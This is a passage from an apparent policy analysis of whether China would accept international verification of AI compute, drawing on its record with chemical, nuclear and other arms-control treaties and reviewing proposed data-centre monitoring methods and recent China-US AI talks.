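Even the chip count is more sensitive than an inventory of chemicals. Serial numbers on smuggled chips could lead American investigators to the sellers. A hall full of Huawei chips would show Washington how well its export controls were working and perhaps where to tighten them. Utilisation records would show how often those chips failed. China has reason to hide this information whether it reveals weakness, which invites pressure, or strength, which invites new controls.

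A model's weights are the easiest secret to steal. A trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up about a terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive. A thief would get the finished model without the months of work or the thousands of chips needed to make it. This risk is smaller for China because companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot already publish the weights of their main models. These companies would lose more if their unreleased models, training data or methods for making training cheaper leaked.

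Military work is probably the greater obstacle. One cluster of chips may serve companies, government agencies and the armed forces, and an inspector could tell from its logs when military demand rose and by how much. The location of chips is sensitive too. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that armed forces which see chips as part of their strength will not want a rival to know where they all are. The host of an inspection at the ink factory can hide the recipe and still account for the thiodiglycol, but a data centre operator who hides the workload also hides most of the evidence about the size of the run.

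### Secrecy and data laws

Chinese law already discourages companies from telling foreigners the kinds of things an inspector would learn in a data centre. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval, and it sets stricter rules for data that the state considers important. In 2023 China widened its Counter-Espionage Law to cover documents and data "related to national security and interests", even if they are not formally state secrets. A revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, also protects "work secrets", meaning unclassified information that could cause harm if leaked. These categories are vague, so an engineer could not be sure which of an inspector's questions were safe to answer.

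Beijing could still accept an agreement it wanted, because it could exempt treaty inspectors from these laws. It already lets OPCW staff see company records and interview workers. Without an exemption, Chinese companies could not take part in verification on their own initiative, as American companies might.

The laws matter most for methods that depend on people. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical, and the others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, though of uncertain effectiveness. In China, an employee who told foreigners about a hidden data centre would risk prosecution as a spy. The methods that need the least new technology are therefore among the hardest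 to use in China.

### Checks that reveal less

Engineers are trying to develop ways for data centres to demonstrate compliance without revealing other information, as chemical plants already can. One approach uses a feature of some AI chips called "confidential computing", which keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. Such a chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. An inspector could check the signature without seeing the data.

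*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a working prototype from November. Its software for running a model starts only after a check confirms that the chip is in secure mode and that its attestation is valid. The researchers also found that the messages leaving the system matched those it had declared to users. But the prototype protects the users of an AI service, who are willing to trust the chip's manufacturer, while rival governments may not be. China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the H20, and Washington would hardly trust a Huawei chip's attestation. Harack and colleagues add that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

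Another approach puts the monitoring equipment outside the chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It computes a fingerprint of each message and sends the inspectors only the fingerprints, while the operator keeps the messages. Later, the inspectors pick some fingerprints at random, and the operator has to send the matching messages to a secure facility, which repeats the data centre's computation and reports whether the results agree. The operator cannot alter a message afterwards, because it would no longer match its fingerprint. An optical splitter on the inspectors' line lets the operator confirm that nothing else is sent.

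Random sampling keeps the number of checks manageable. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspectors test k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If one record in a thousand is false, inspectors have a 96% chance of detecting a false record with 3,200 tests, however much traffic the data centre handles. If only one in ten thousand is false, they need about 32,000 tests for the same chance.

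So far this exists only as a detailed specification, though the researchers think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. It mainly covers traffic between a model and its users. The device would make the results of undeclared work hard to send out through the monitored cables, but it would not prevent the work, and it could not find a secret data centre. Guards or sensors would also be needed to stop anyone carrying the results out of the building.

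Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because harmless rounding differences often cause the same model to produce slightly different results from the same input. *DiFR* (2025) presents a method that allows for these differences. It compares each piece of output with what a trusted copy of the model would have produced using the same random numbers. In tests, the method detected almost perfectly whether an operator had substituted a compressed, cheaper version of the model, using no more than 300 tokens, the word fragments in which models write. A variant that also records traces of the model's internal calculations needed only two tokens. This is good evidence that inspectors could check which model produced an answer, but the method would not show them what else the chips were doing.

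To find out, inspectors could add up the declared work and see how much computing time is left over. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips running at full speed for 100 days could perform 8.6 × 10^25 operations. If the inspectors can confirm jobs that fill 97% of the chips' time, any hidden run on those chips can have used at most about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, whatever its purpose. But to confirm the declared jobs, they would have to repeat some of them in a data centre that both sides trusted to keep secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this "a tall order".

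Electricity meters reveal less about the work, which makes it easier to hide. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (October 2026) examined how much undeclared computing an operator could hide behind a truthful power reading. The energy needed for one operation varies with the chip, its internal software, the cooling and the format of the numbers, and the operator can choose the format for a hidden job. Inspectors could narrow the uncertainty by measuring the declared work on their own machines, but those machines would not behave exactly like the ones under inspection. The study even checked whether chips of the same model differed from one another.

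Trials on larger systems have begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a 2026 article by the hardware engineering company Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network taps with the *DiFR* method on one rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its failures and successes. The article gives no results from either project. A rack holds a few dozen chips, whereas Cankaya and colleagues want their device to work for clusters of 100,000 chips or more.

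Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could probably get around the technical methods until research had made substantial progress. The newer tests solve some of the component problems, but none has tried a complete system against a state's intelligence services. Beijing would therefore have to accept the risk to its secrets largely on the basis of designs and small trials.

### Whether better monitoring makes agreement easier

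Better technology may not stop inspectors from learning more than they need to. Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, considers an agreement under which the United States and China declare training runs above a certain size. The tools that help inspectors detect an undeclared run would also help them draw other conclusions from the same data. A series of harmless-looking attestations could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps in them could show how often its chips break down. Analysts could combine these clues with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements. They could also store the data until a better AI system could extract more from it.

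Daley thinks this could start a vicious circle. A government that fears such analysis restricts the data it provides. The other side becomes less certain of compliance, and the agreement's opponents on that side demand more access, which increases the first government's fear. Deciding how much uncertainty to accept is a political choice as much as a technical one. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

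The argument is plausible, but Daley does not measure how much information would leak. It also applies far more to continuous reporting than to an annual chip count, which gives analysts only one set of figures a year. Less frequent reporting would protect more secrets, but a 100-day training run could start and finish between two reports. China would have to choose between exposing more of its own activity and getting later warning of American activity.

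Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They assume difficult conditions, including training runs spread over many small data centres and an agreement that covers military and intelligence work. They still think governments could probably find a workable balance between transparency and security for most of the agreements they studied. They conclude that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. Monitoring devices outside the chips might take only months to develop, while new security features inside the chips would take years to spread. But they expect verification to remain very difficult for AI in mobile weapons.

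Their main proposal is a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard together. Each government could run secret tests on the other's data there, and only the results would leave the building. This would address much of Daley's concern, because an analyst could learn little from a pass or fail alone. But the number and timing of the tests would still reveal something about the work behind them. China would also have to send some of its most sensitive data to a building that American engineers had helped construct.

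Harack and colleagues also advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware. This would recreate some of the separation that made chemical plants fairly safe to open to inspectors. But China's policy of military-civil fusion makes such separation harder, and the American armed forces rent computing power from commercial cloud providers. Moving military work to separate data centres would be expensive for both countries and reduce their flexibility.

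## Testing the explanation on other treaties

All five conditions held for the chemical treaty, so it cannot show which of them China needed. Other agreements had different benefits and drawbacks for China, so they are better evidence of what it does when a condition is missing. The most useful comparison is the nuclear test ban, which China signed in 1996 even though it restricted the weapons Chinese leaders valued most.

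### What the test ban cost China

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, negotiated in Geneva from January 1994 to August 1996, forbids all nuclear explosions, military or civilian. According to Gill and Medeiros, it was the first multilateral treaty in which China agreed to cap its own weapons under verifiable conditions. China had already joined treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of Antarctica, outer space and the seabed, but those did not restrict any forces it had.

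China was halfway through a series of weapons tests when the ban came. Gallagher (2019) explains in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* that China's new mobile missiles needed smaller and lighter warheads. China also wanted to add safety features to prevent accidental detonation, and was considering missiles that carry several warheads each.

By 1996 China had conducted about 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000. According to *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu, 2025), the treaty froze this disparity and locked China's programme at a low technical level. Wu, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks it mainly harmed warhead reliability and the design of new warheads. A country with few test results finds it harder to be confident that a modified warhead will work.

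China's armed forces and weapons scientists did not oppose a ban in principle, but argued that the country was not technically ready for one. They feared that future American missile defences could stop the few Chinese missiles that survived a first strike. The testing schedule suggests that they were in a hurry. China conducted six tests in the 25 months from June 1994 to July 1996. At its average pace since 1964, the number would have been

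45 tests ÷ 381 months × 25 months ≈ 3.

Chinese negotiators probably also delayed the talks deliberately. They asked for an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as blasting for construction, and insisted on rules that would restrict inspections. In June 1996 China announced that it would stop nuclear testing after one more test, and soon afterwards it dropped its main objections.

China may have given up less than its military claimed. In 1999 the Chinese government said it had mastered the neutron bomb and the miniaturisation of warheads in the 1970s and 1980s. If so, its leaders may have been fairly confident in their arsenal by 1996. But Beijing said this to rebut an American allegation that it had stolen warhead designs, so it had a reason to exaggerate. The ban also limits new designs, not the number of warheads, and Wu cites estimates that China's stockpile grew from about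 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025. Even so, China gave up far more than it did under the chemical treaty, and its military said so at the time.

### Why China signed anyway

By early 1996 China was the only recognised nuclear power still testing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had stopped between 1990 and 1992, and France finished its last series in January 1996. Developing countries, which China claimed to speak for, overwhelmingly wanted a test ban. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near the Chinese test site at Lop Nor, formally protested about environmental damage. When China announced its moratorium in July 1996, it described the decision partly as "a response to the appeal of the vast number of non-nuclear-weapon states".

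Japan applied financial pressure by suspending grants to China after a nuclear test in May 1995, and in August it froze them for the rest of the year. After China's last test, Japan considered also withholding its low-interest loans, which made up most of its official funding for China, but decided against it. Once China had signed the test ban treaty, the two governments began negotiating new loans of about $5.3 billion for 1996 to 1998, and Japan said in March 1997 that it would restore the grants.

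This pressure probably had some effect, but it does not explain China's decision to sign. China tested twice more in 1996 while the loans were at risk, although some analysts believed it had cancelled a test in autumn 1995 to protect its aid. The aid cut looks more like a loss China accepted to keep testing than the reason it signed.

The Foreign Ministry argued for signing. It said that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake, and that a ban would create calmer conditions for economic growth and encourage the United States and Russia to disarm further. The leadership sided with the ministry against the military. Gill and Medeiros point out that the ministry appealed to national interest and did not argue that arms control was valuable in itself.

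Gallagher gives more weight to how Chinese leaders saw the world after the Cold War. Washington and Moscow were cutting their arsenals, and Chinese officials believed that both were moving towards China's view that a small retaliatory force is enough. They concluded that China could deter an attack without more nuclear tests. This is compatible with Gill and Medeiros's account, because leaders who thought their deterrent was adequate could give in to pressure that they might otherwise have resisted.

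The test ban therefore contradicts the simplest version of the explanation for China's record on chemical weapons, which is that China accepts limits only on weapons it has little use for. In 1996 China accepted a real military disadvantage, although in circumstances that would be hard to reproduce. Every other declared nuclear power had stopped testing, and most of the world wanted China to stop too.

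### How far outsiders can check the test ban

China gave up more capability than secrecy when it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Verification relies mainly on a planned network of 321 monitoring stations worldwide, which detect explosions in the ground, oceans and atmosphere and sample the air for radioactive particles. The treaty assigns 11 of these stations to China, along with one laboratory. The treaty's organisation in Vienna certified the first Chinese station in December 2016, twenty years after China signed, and had certified five by early 2018. A station can detect a test, but it reveals almost nothing about how a warhead works. It also detects explosions abroad, so it is useful to China as well as to the countries that want to monitor China.

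The treaty also provides for on-site inspections when a member suspects a test. The United States wanted a "red light" rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the treaty's executive council votes to stop it. China wanted a "green light" rule, under which the council must approve each one. According to Medeiros's *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (2001), the two governments settled on a green light rule that requires 30 votes. The council is to have 51 members.

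China accepted the opposite rule for chemical weapons, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 of 41 council members vote to stop it. If 20 members of each council supported an inspection and the rest abstained, the chemical inspection would go ahead but the nuclear one would not. The difference may only reflect China's greater influence over the nuclear rules, since it joined the test ban talks at the start and the chemical talks near the end. But the reason China gave was that powerful countries could use inspections for espionage, and it had more to hide at Lop Nor, its nuclear test site, than in its chemical plants.

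The inspection rule in the nuclear test ban treaty has never been used, because on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect, and that requires 44 named states to ratify it. China and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. According to Gallagher, China has promised to ratify as soon as the United States does, so its acceptance of inspections depends on a vote in the US Senate.

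China says it has kept its moratorium on nuclear tests for 30 years, and *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion article in the state-run China Daily, presents this as proof of its reliability. Lederer's Associated Press article *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that in late 2025 President Trump accused China and Russia of secret tests, which both denied. If China has complied, it has done so despite growing reasons to test. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the US Senate rejected the test ban treaty later that year, and in 2002 the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences.

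The test ban is good evidence that China will sometimes limit a capability it values. It is much weaker evidence that China would let foreigners inspect that capability, because no foreign inspector has ever entered the Lop Nor test site under the treaty. An AI agreement would probably require China to accept both limits and inspections.

### Nuclear arms talks with Washington and Moscow

China has always refused to negotiate cuts to its nuclear forces with the United States and Russia. In the early 1980s it said it would consider talks once the two superpowers had halved their arsenals. By 1988, as their negotiations progressed, it had changed the condition to "drastic" or "substantial" reductions, which let Beijing decide when the cuts were enough. China still will not consider reductions before the other two make them, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New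 Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*.

Secrecy may be a greater obstacle to missile cuts than the loss of military strength. The United States and the Soviet Union verified their treaties by exchanging data about missiles and bases and then inspecting them. China has a smaller force and fears that an enemy who knew where its missiles were could destroy most of them in a first strike. Rust (2025) argues in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* that more openness would not necessarily be a good sign, because it could mean that China was moving away from a defensive posture.

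Public pressure has not changed this policy. Wu says the first Trump administration tried in 2020 to shame China into talks and failed. In August 2026, the month after China tested a submarine-launched missile, about 40 countries joined an American statement that called on all states to give 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile launches. China Daily's *US false missile test narrative exposes blatant double standards* (2026) reports that China's disarmament ambassador rejected the statement and said China had never joined the voluntary code the statement relied on. The article also says China had told the United States and other countries about its launch in advance. If so, China was willing to give notice but not to accept a duty to give it, at least when its main rival was leading the campaign.

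### Three cheaper commitments

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its Additional Protocol, an agreement that each state signs separately, gives inspectors more information and broader access. China's version took effect in March 2002, before that of any other recognised nuclear power, but it is a weak precedent for intrusive inspection because the terms for nuclear powers are much lighter. States without nuclear weapons must open their whole nuclear programme to the agency, whereas China offers only the civilian facilities it chooses. China's protocol mainly requires reports on nuclear trade and cooperation with states that have no nuclear weapons. It therefore helps the IAEA find secret programmes in other countries, but has little bearing on China's own weapons.

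Biological weapons would have been a harder test. China joined the treaty against them in 1984, and from 1995 to 2001 governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. China supported a protocol in principle but was cautious about on-site measures and wanted tight limits on them. This fits the view that China cares most about secrecy, because a visitor to a biological laboratory could see valuable research on drugs or defences against disease. But many other governments had similar worries. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, so China never had to decide whether to accept it. China's later calls to resume the talks are weak evidence of what it would accept, since it could expect the United States to keep objecting.

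The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms asks governments to report their imports and exports of major weapons each year. It involves no inspections. China reported from the start but left out some transfers that other sources recorded. It did not report in 1998 and 1999, officially because the United States had listed weapons sold to Taiwan, which Beijing does not recognise as a state. China resumed reporting in 2007, after saying that the American entries had stopped.

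The lapse matters because reporting was such a small burden on China. If a dispute over Taiwan could interrupt this commitment, another could interrupt an AI agreement, however easy it was to keep. In July 2024, China likewise suspended arms control consultations with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan. OPCW inspections have been far steadier, perhaps partly because the OPCW belongs to all its members, so China could not punish the United States by turning inspectors away.

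### The cases side by side

The table rates each case on the main drawbacks and benefits. "Leverage" means any way the agreement lets China put pressure on other states, such as through its claim on Japan. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Agreement | Military cost | Economic gain | Leverage | Secrecy cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Very low | Modest: protects trade | Strong: claim on Japan | Low | Joined in 1997; hundreds of inspections |
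| Nuclear test ban | High | Modest: Japanese aid resumed | Some: binds other nuclear powers | Low for stations, higher for on-site inspections | Signed in 1996 and stopped testing; not ratified |
| Nuclear arms talks | High | None | Some: possible limits on larger arsenals | Very high | Refused |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | None | Some: eases nuclear trade | Slight: helps expose programmes elsewhere | Low | In force since 2002 |
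| Biological weapons protocol | Low: treaty already bans the weapons | Small | Slight | High | Cautious; talks collapsed before a decision |
| UN arms register | Very low | None | None | Low | Reported, stopped over Taiwan, resumed in 2007 |

The risk of exposing secrets matches China's decisions better than the military sacrifice involved. China accepted a large military sacrifice once, for the test ban, but in none of these cases has it let foreign inspectors work regularly at sites that hold its main military secrets. Economic gain explains little, because China gained nothing economically from joining the register, and the sums involved in the other cases were small.

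Six cases are too few to prove a pattern, and they are not independent, because the same government made all the decisions, most of them in the 1990s. The point about secrecy rests on one clear refusal and one unfinished negotiation. In the nuclear talks, both drawbacks were large, so that case alone cannot show which mattered more. Still, the pattern suggests that the chemical precedent is a weak guide to AI inspections, because inspecting large data centres would expose far more than inspecting chemical plants does.

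### Reputation, pressure and learning

A rival explanation gives less weight to costs and gains. It holds that China became more cooperative in the 1980s and 1990s because its officials spent years in international institutions, cared what other governments thought of them, and came to see arms control differently. Johnston (2007) made the best-known case for this view in *Social States*. He studied Chinese diplomats in four settings, including the test ban talks, and described three processes: mimicking, in which newcomers copy how the group behaves; social influence, in which they seek status and avoid disapproval; and persuasion, in which they change their minds.

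The processes lead to different expectations about AI. Officials who have been persuaded should support verification in new fields and keep supporting it after the pressure fades. Officials who only want approval should cooperate while a large, respected audience is watching. Officials who merely copy procedures may do so without giving up anything important.

There is evidence that Chinese officials had more opportunity to learn. Medeiros reports that by about 2000 China had three to four times as many arms control experts as it had twenty years earlier. Stanford University began hosting Chinese scholars in the early 1980s, and some people trained in such programmes later taught arms control at Chinese universities. In his 2002 dissertation, Medeiros combines the learning explanation with one based on interests, arguing that the effect of American pressure also depended on whether China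 accepted the norm and had the staff to carry out its promises. The pressure worked much better for nuclear exports than for missile exports, where Chinese companies continued to assist Iran and Pakistan.

Two decisions fit the reputation explanation well. One is China's commitment to the test ban. In 1996 Johnston himself, using evidence up to the previous autumn, predicted that China would not commit to a ban that year if the ban would hold back its weapons development. China did commit, so Johnston, a leading expert who reasoned from China's interests, had underestimated its willingness to cooperate.

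China also joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, after condemning it for decades as unfair to developing countries. According to Medeiros, it changed its position mainly because the superpowers had begun to cut their arsenals and more developing countries had accepted the treaty. Joining gave China better access to American nuclear technology, but Gallagher thinks the prospect of this had not been enough to persuade it to join earlier. China had to give up little, however, because the treaty recognises it as a nuclear power and lets it keep its weapons.

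*Coercive Engagement*, a study of American policy towards China, offers a different account of the test ban. It argues that the United States and its allies used "rhetorical entrapment", trapping China by appealing to its own public commitments. China had called for nuclear disarmament for decades, so it could not easily oppose a ban on tests once the other powers supported one, even if it had not changed its mind. If this is right, China's public statements about AI matter more than its experience with chemical inspectors.

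Other evidence suggests that persuasion had a limited effect. Gallagher rejects the idea that China signed because it had learned to think about arms control as Americans do. Almost thirty years after China signed, Wu still urges it to begin "nuclear learning" and to stop seeing arms control as a tool that stronger states use against it. His longer article, *Keeping Pace with the Times* (Wu 2025), describes a Chinese tradition that puts military capability ahead of reassurance and keeps much secret. Wu would have less reason to call for change if decades of meetings had persuaded the officials who run China's nuclear policy.

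China also refused to sign the Ottawa Treaty, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which most governments have joined. *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought* (Olson, 2012), a review of Johnston's book, notes that Johnston acknowledged this refusal as a possible counterexample. The United States and Russia also stayed out, so China was less isolated than it had been over nuclear tests. Olson also points out that much of Johnston's evidence comes from anonymous interviews held between 1996 and 2001. Other researchers cannot check these interviews, and the officials who decide on AI today belong to a later generation.

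An explanation based on interests can include reputation by counting disapproval as one more harm to China's interests. On that reading, the test ban shows that the harm can be large when nearly everyone disapproves and China's rivals have accepted the same limit. The nuclear talks, the dispute over launch notices and the landmine treaty show that disapproval alone is often not enough to secure China's agreement. The Additional Protocol fits both explanations, interests and reputation, since both predict that China would accept something that burdened it so little. The arms register somewhat favours interests, because concern for its image did not keep China reporting. The biological talks also favour interests, but only slightly.

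This mixed record is consistent with Johnston's later article *Failure of Engagement* (2019), which stresses how much China's policies vary from one international norm to another. A government with such varied policies probably has no general attitude to inspections that we could infer from its acceptance of the chemical treaty.

If learning were nevertheless the main cause, China's record on chemical inspections would be a better guide to its acceptance of AI inspections than the five conditions suggest. Ministries, companies and local officials have received inspectors hundreds of times without disaster, and some of that experience could make AI inspections less frightening. But most of the people with that experience work in the chemical industry or for its regulators, while military and security officials would have a large say over data centres.

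### Why cheap cooperation is weak evidence

A simple calculation shows how much each case should change an estimate of whether China would accept burdensome inspections. It treats every government as either willing or unwilling to accept them, and starts with a 30% probability that China is willing. That figure and all the probabilities below are illustrative assumptions that nobody has measured.

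Joining the chemical treaty was attractive enough that even an unwilling government would probably have done it. Say that a willing government joins with 95% probability and an unwilling one with 80%. Among 1,000 imaginary governments, 300 are willing and 285 of those join. Of the 700 unwilling ones, 560 join. The share of willing governments among those that joined is

285 ÷ (285 + 560) ≈ 34%.

Learning that China joined raises the observer's estimate of the probability that its government is willing from 30% to only 34%, because a willing government would be very likely to join and an unwilling one almost as likely.

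The same method gives larger changes for costlier decisions. Each row starts afresh from 30%.

| What China did | Probability if willing | Probability if unwilling | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the chemical treaty | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| Signed the test ban | 80% | 30% | 53% |
| Refused nuclear arms talks | 40% | 90% | 16% |

The test ban does the most to raise the estimate of China's willingness to accept burdensome inspections, because an unwilling government would have had good reasons to stay out. China's refusal of nuclear talks lowers the estimate less than one might expect, because even a government willing to accept such inspections elsewhere might refuse to negotiate over its nuclear deterrent.

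Applying the rows in succession, using each result as the starting point for the next, would wrongly treat the decisions as independent evidence, because some of the same motives lay behind several of them. For example, a desire to repair its image after 1989 could have encouraged China both to join the chemical treaty and to sign the test ban. In that case, the second decision would add less to what the first had shown.

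The results also depend on how we interpret the history. If China's isolation in 1996 was so great that even an unwilling government would have had a 60% chance of signing the test ban, rather than 30%, the estimate rises only to 36%, little more than for the chemical treaty. The test ban also limited weapons, and its on-site inspections have never begun, which is another reason to put an unwilling government's chance of signing above 30%.

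The calculation assumes that China's willingness to accept inspections is fixed and that its decisions are evidence of that willingness. If receiving inspectors made Chinese officials more willing to receive others, the starting estimate should be higher than 30%. Supporting that higher estimate would require evidence that attitudes changed in the agencies that would control access to data centres. Further chemical inspections would not provide this evidence, because a government that simply found them little burden would accept them too.

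## What China has said and done about outside checks on AI

China's statements and agreements on AI are better evidence of whether it would accept AI inspections than its treaty decisions, most of which it made decades ago about other technologies. Since 2023 it has called for global AI rules, founded an international AI organisation and agreed to talks with the United States. None of these steps gives foreigners a way to check what happens in a Chinese data centre. It is unclear whether Beijing opposes such checks or has not yet had to discuss them.

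### The 2025 white paper

China's State Council Information Office published the white paper that gives the chemical inspection totals in November 2025. Its passage on AI covers only military uses. There, China supports a "universally inclusive international mechanism" and a governance framework based on broad consensus. It wants people to keep control of weapons systems and bear final responsibility for them. It opposes AI arms races, ideological blocs, broad claims of national security and "deliberately created sci-tech barriers", which must include the American chip controls.

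The passage does not mention verification, inspection or limits on computing power. The closest it comes is a call for quality control and a way to respond to risks, but that call appears in a paragraph about how China manages its own military AI.

The white paper's silence on verifying AI commitments does not amount to a refusal. The paper also doesn't mention verification where it calls for a binding treaty against weapons in space, and the draft space treaty that China and Russia revised in 2014 left verification to a possible later protocol. China may prefer to settle principles first. But it does ask for checks when it wants them. In the same white paper, it urges the OPCW to strengthen its verification of the chemical weapons Japan abandoned.

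Two passages on other subjects suggest how Beijing might respond to a proposal for AI inspections. In the section on cyberspace, China says states have the right to exercise jurisdiction over information infrastructure and data on their territory, and to protect them from interference and theft. Data centres are part of that infrastructure. China could still consent to inspections, as it did for its chemical plants, but officials who dislike a proposal could cite this principle against it. On nuclear weapons, China says transparency should be voluntary and suit each country's conditions, and that openness about intentions and policies currently matters most. If China took the same view of AI, it would offer policy statements instead of a list of its chips.

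The paper also says that China "considers issues on their own merits" in arms control. This statement fits the view that China weighs each inspection proposal separately and has no general policy of accepting them, although most governments would make the same statement.

### The organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) that WAICO will promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Xi described WAICO as a response to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

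WAICO's founding members include Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July. That brought the number of signatories to at least 34. The United States, all the EU states, Japan, South Korea and India stayed out, according to Hárs's *WAICO emerges* (2026). WAICO therefore could not oversee an agreement between the two leading AI powers unless the United States joined or gave it a special role.

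Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the agreement article by article. It confines WAICO to civilian AI and lists six functions:

- matching supply and demand for AI among members
- helping countries build AI capacity
- aligning strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- cooperating on research and open-source AI
- promoting global governance in line with the UN's work
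- working with other international organisations

The functions listed for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) do not include inspection. Like the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), WAICO will have a council and a secretariat, but the OPCW's secretariat employs inspectors whom members have promised to admit.

The members could try to add stronger powers later, because WAICO's council may create subsidiary bodies. The council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Two thirds of all members must attend, which means at least 20 of the 29. If all 20 voted, 14 could carry a decision. But a vote to set up a technical committee would hardly oblige a member to open its data centres to inspectors. That would probably require a new agreement. Military computing would remain outside WAICO's remit, and a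 member that disliked the change could leave with a year's notice.

WAICO's other terms also suit cooperation better than enforcement. It needs only three ratifications to begin work, whereas the chemical treaty needed 65. With its council's approval, it may also accept money from companies, which would be a conflict of interest if it had to inspect them.

Some critics see WAICO mainly as a bid for influence. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, a set of comments by European analysts, includes the charge that China built it to "normalize" an alternative to rights-based AI governance. That may be true, but it has little bearing on inspections. Even if China had been open to inspections, it would have had little reason to give WAICO the power to carry them out, because they would have exposed Chinese data centres but not American ones.

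### Talks with the United States

Mutual checks would most naturally come through an agreement with Washington. The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in May 2024, and that November Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. They announced no way to verify this. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, the two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026, when Xi and President Trump discussed them at three meetings.

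| Meeting | What governments published | What leaders and officials said |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | China announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks on "AI protocols" to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September | Both governments announced a dialogue, due to meet by November, and a channel for AI incidents | Xi said AI must develop under human control |
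| Shenzhen, November | China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" | Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed; Bessent said humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI |

In May, Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington had not issued a matching statement by the time the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis published *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

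In September, China and the United States both put something in writing about their AI dialogue. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives its purpose as exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI. China's statement was one page long and light on detail, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while Xinhua wrote only of a dialogue on AI. Xi's remark about human control appears in *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

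The commitments published after the Shenzhen talks covered less than the leaders' remarks. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump gave no details of the guardrails. According to a Voice of America report that month, no written statement after the talks included the understanding on military decisions that Bessent had described.

No known published commitment from these meetings lets either country check the other. There is also no sign that Washington asked for inspections. Bessent said he wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which each government could pursue by making its own companies guard their models better. China's silence on inspections in these talks is therefore only weak evidence that it would refuse them.

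The incident channel comes closest to an exchange of sensitive information, because a government that reports an accident may tell its rival something new. But neither government has said publicly which incidents it must report. Two days before the September announcement, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) that the two sides could name the responsible departments and specify which incidents require notification. His colleague Zhou Bo wanted clear conditions for making contact.

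Even with such rules, each government would report on itself, and the other would have to trust that the report was complete. A channel is also useful only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

### What Chinese experts propose

Chinese scholars have gone further than their government. They do not speak for it, but some advise officials, and their writing shows which ideas they can discuss in public.

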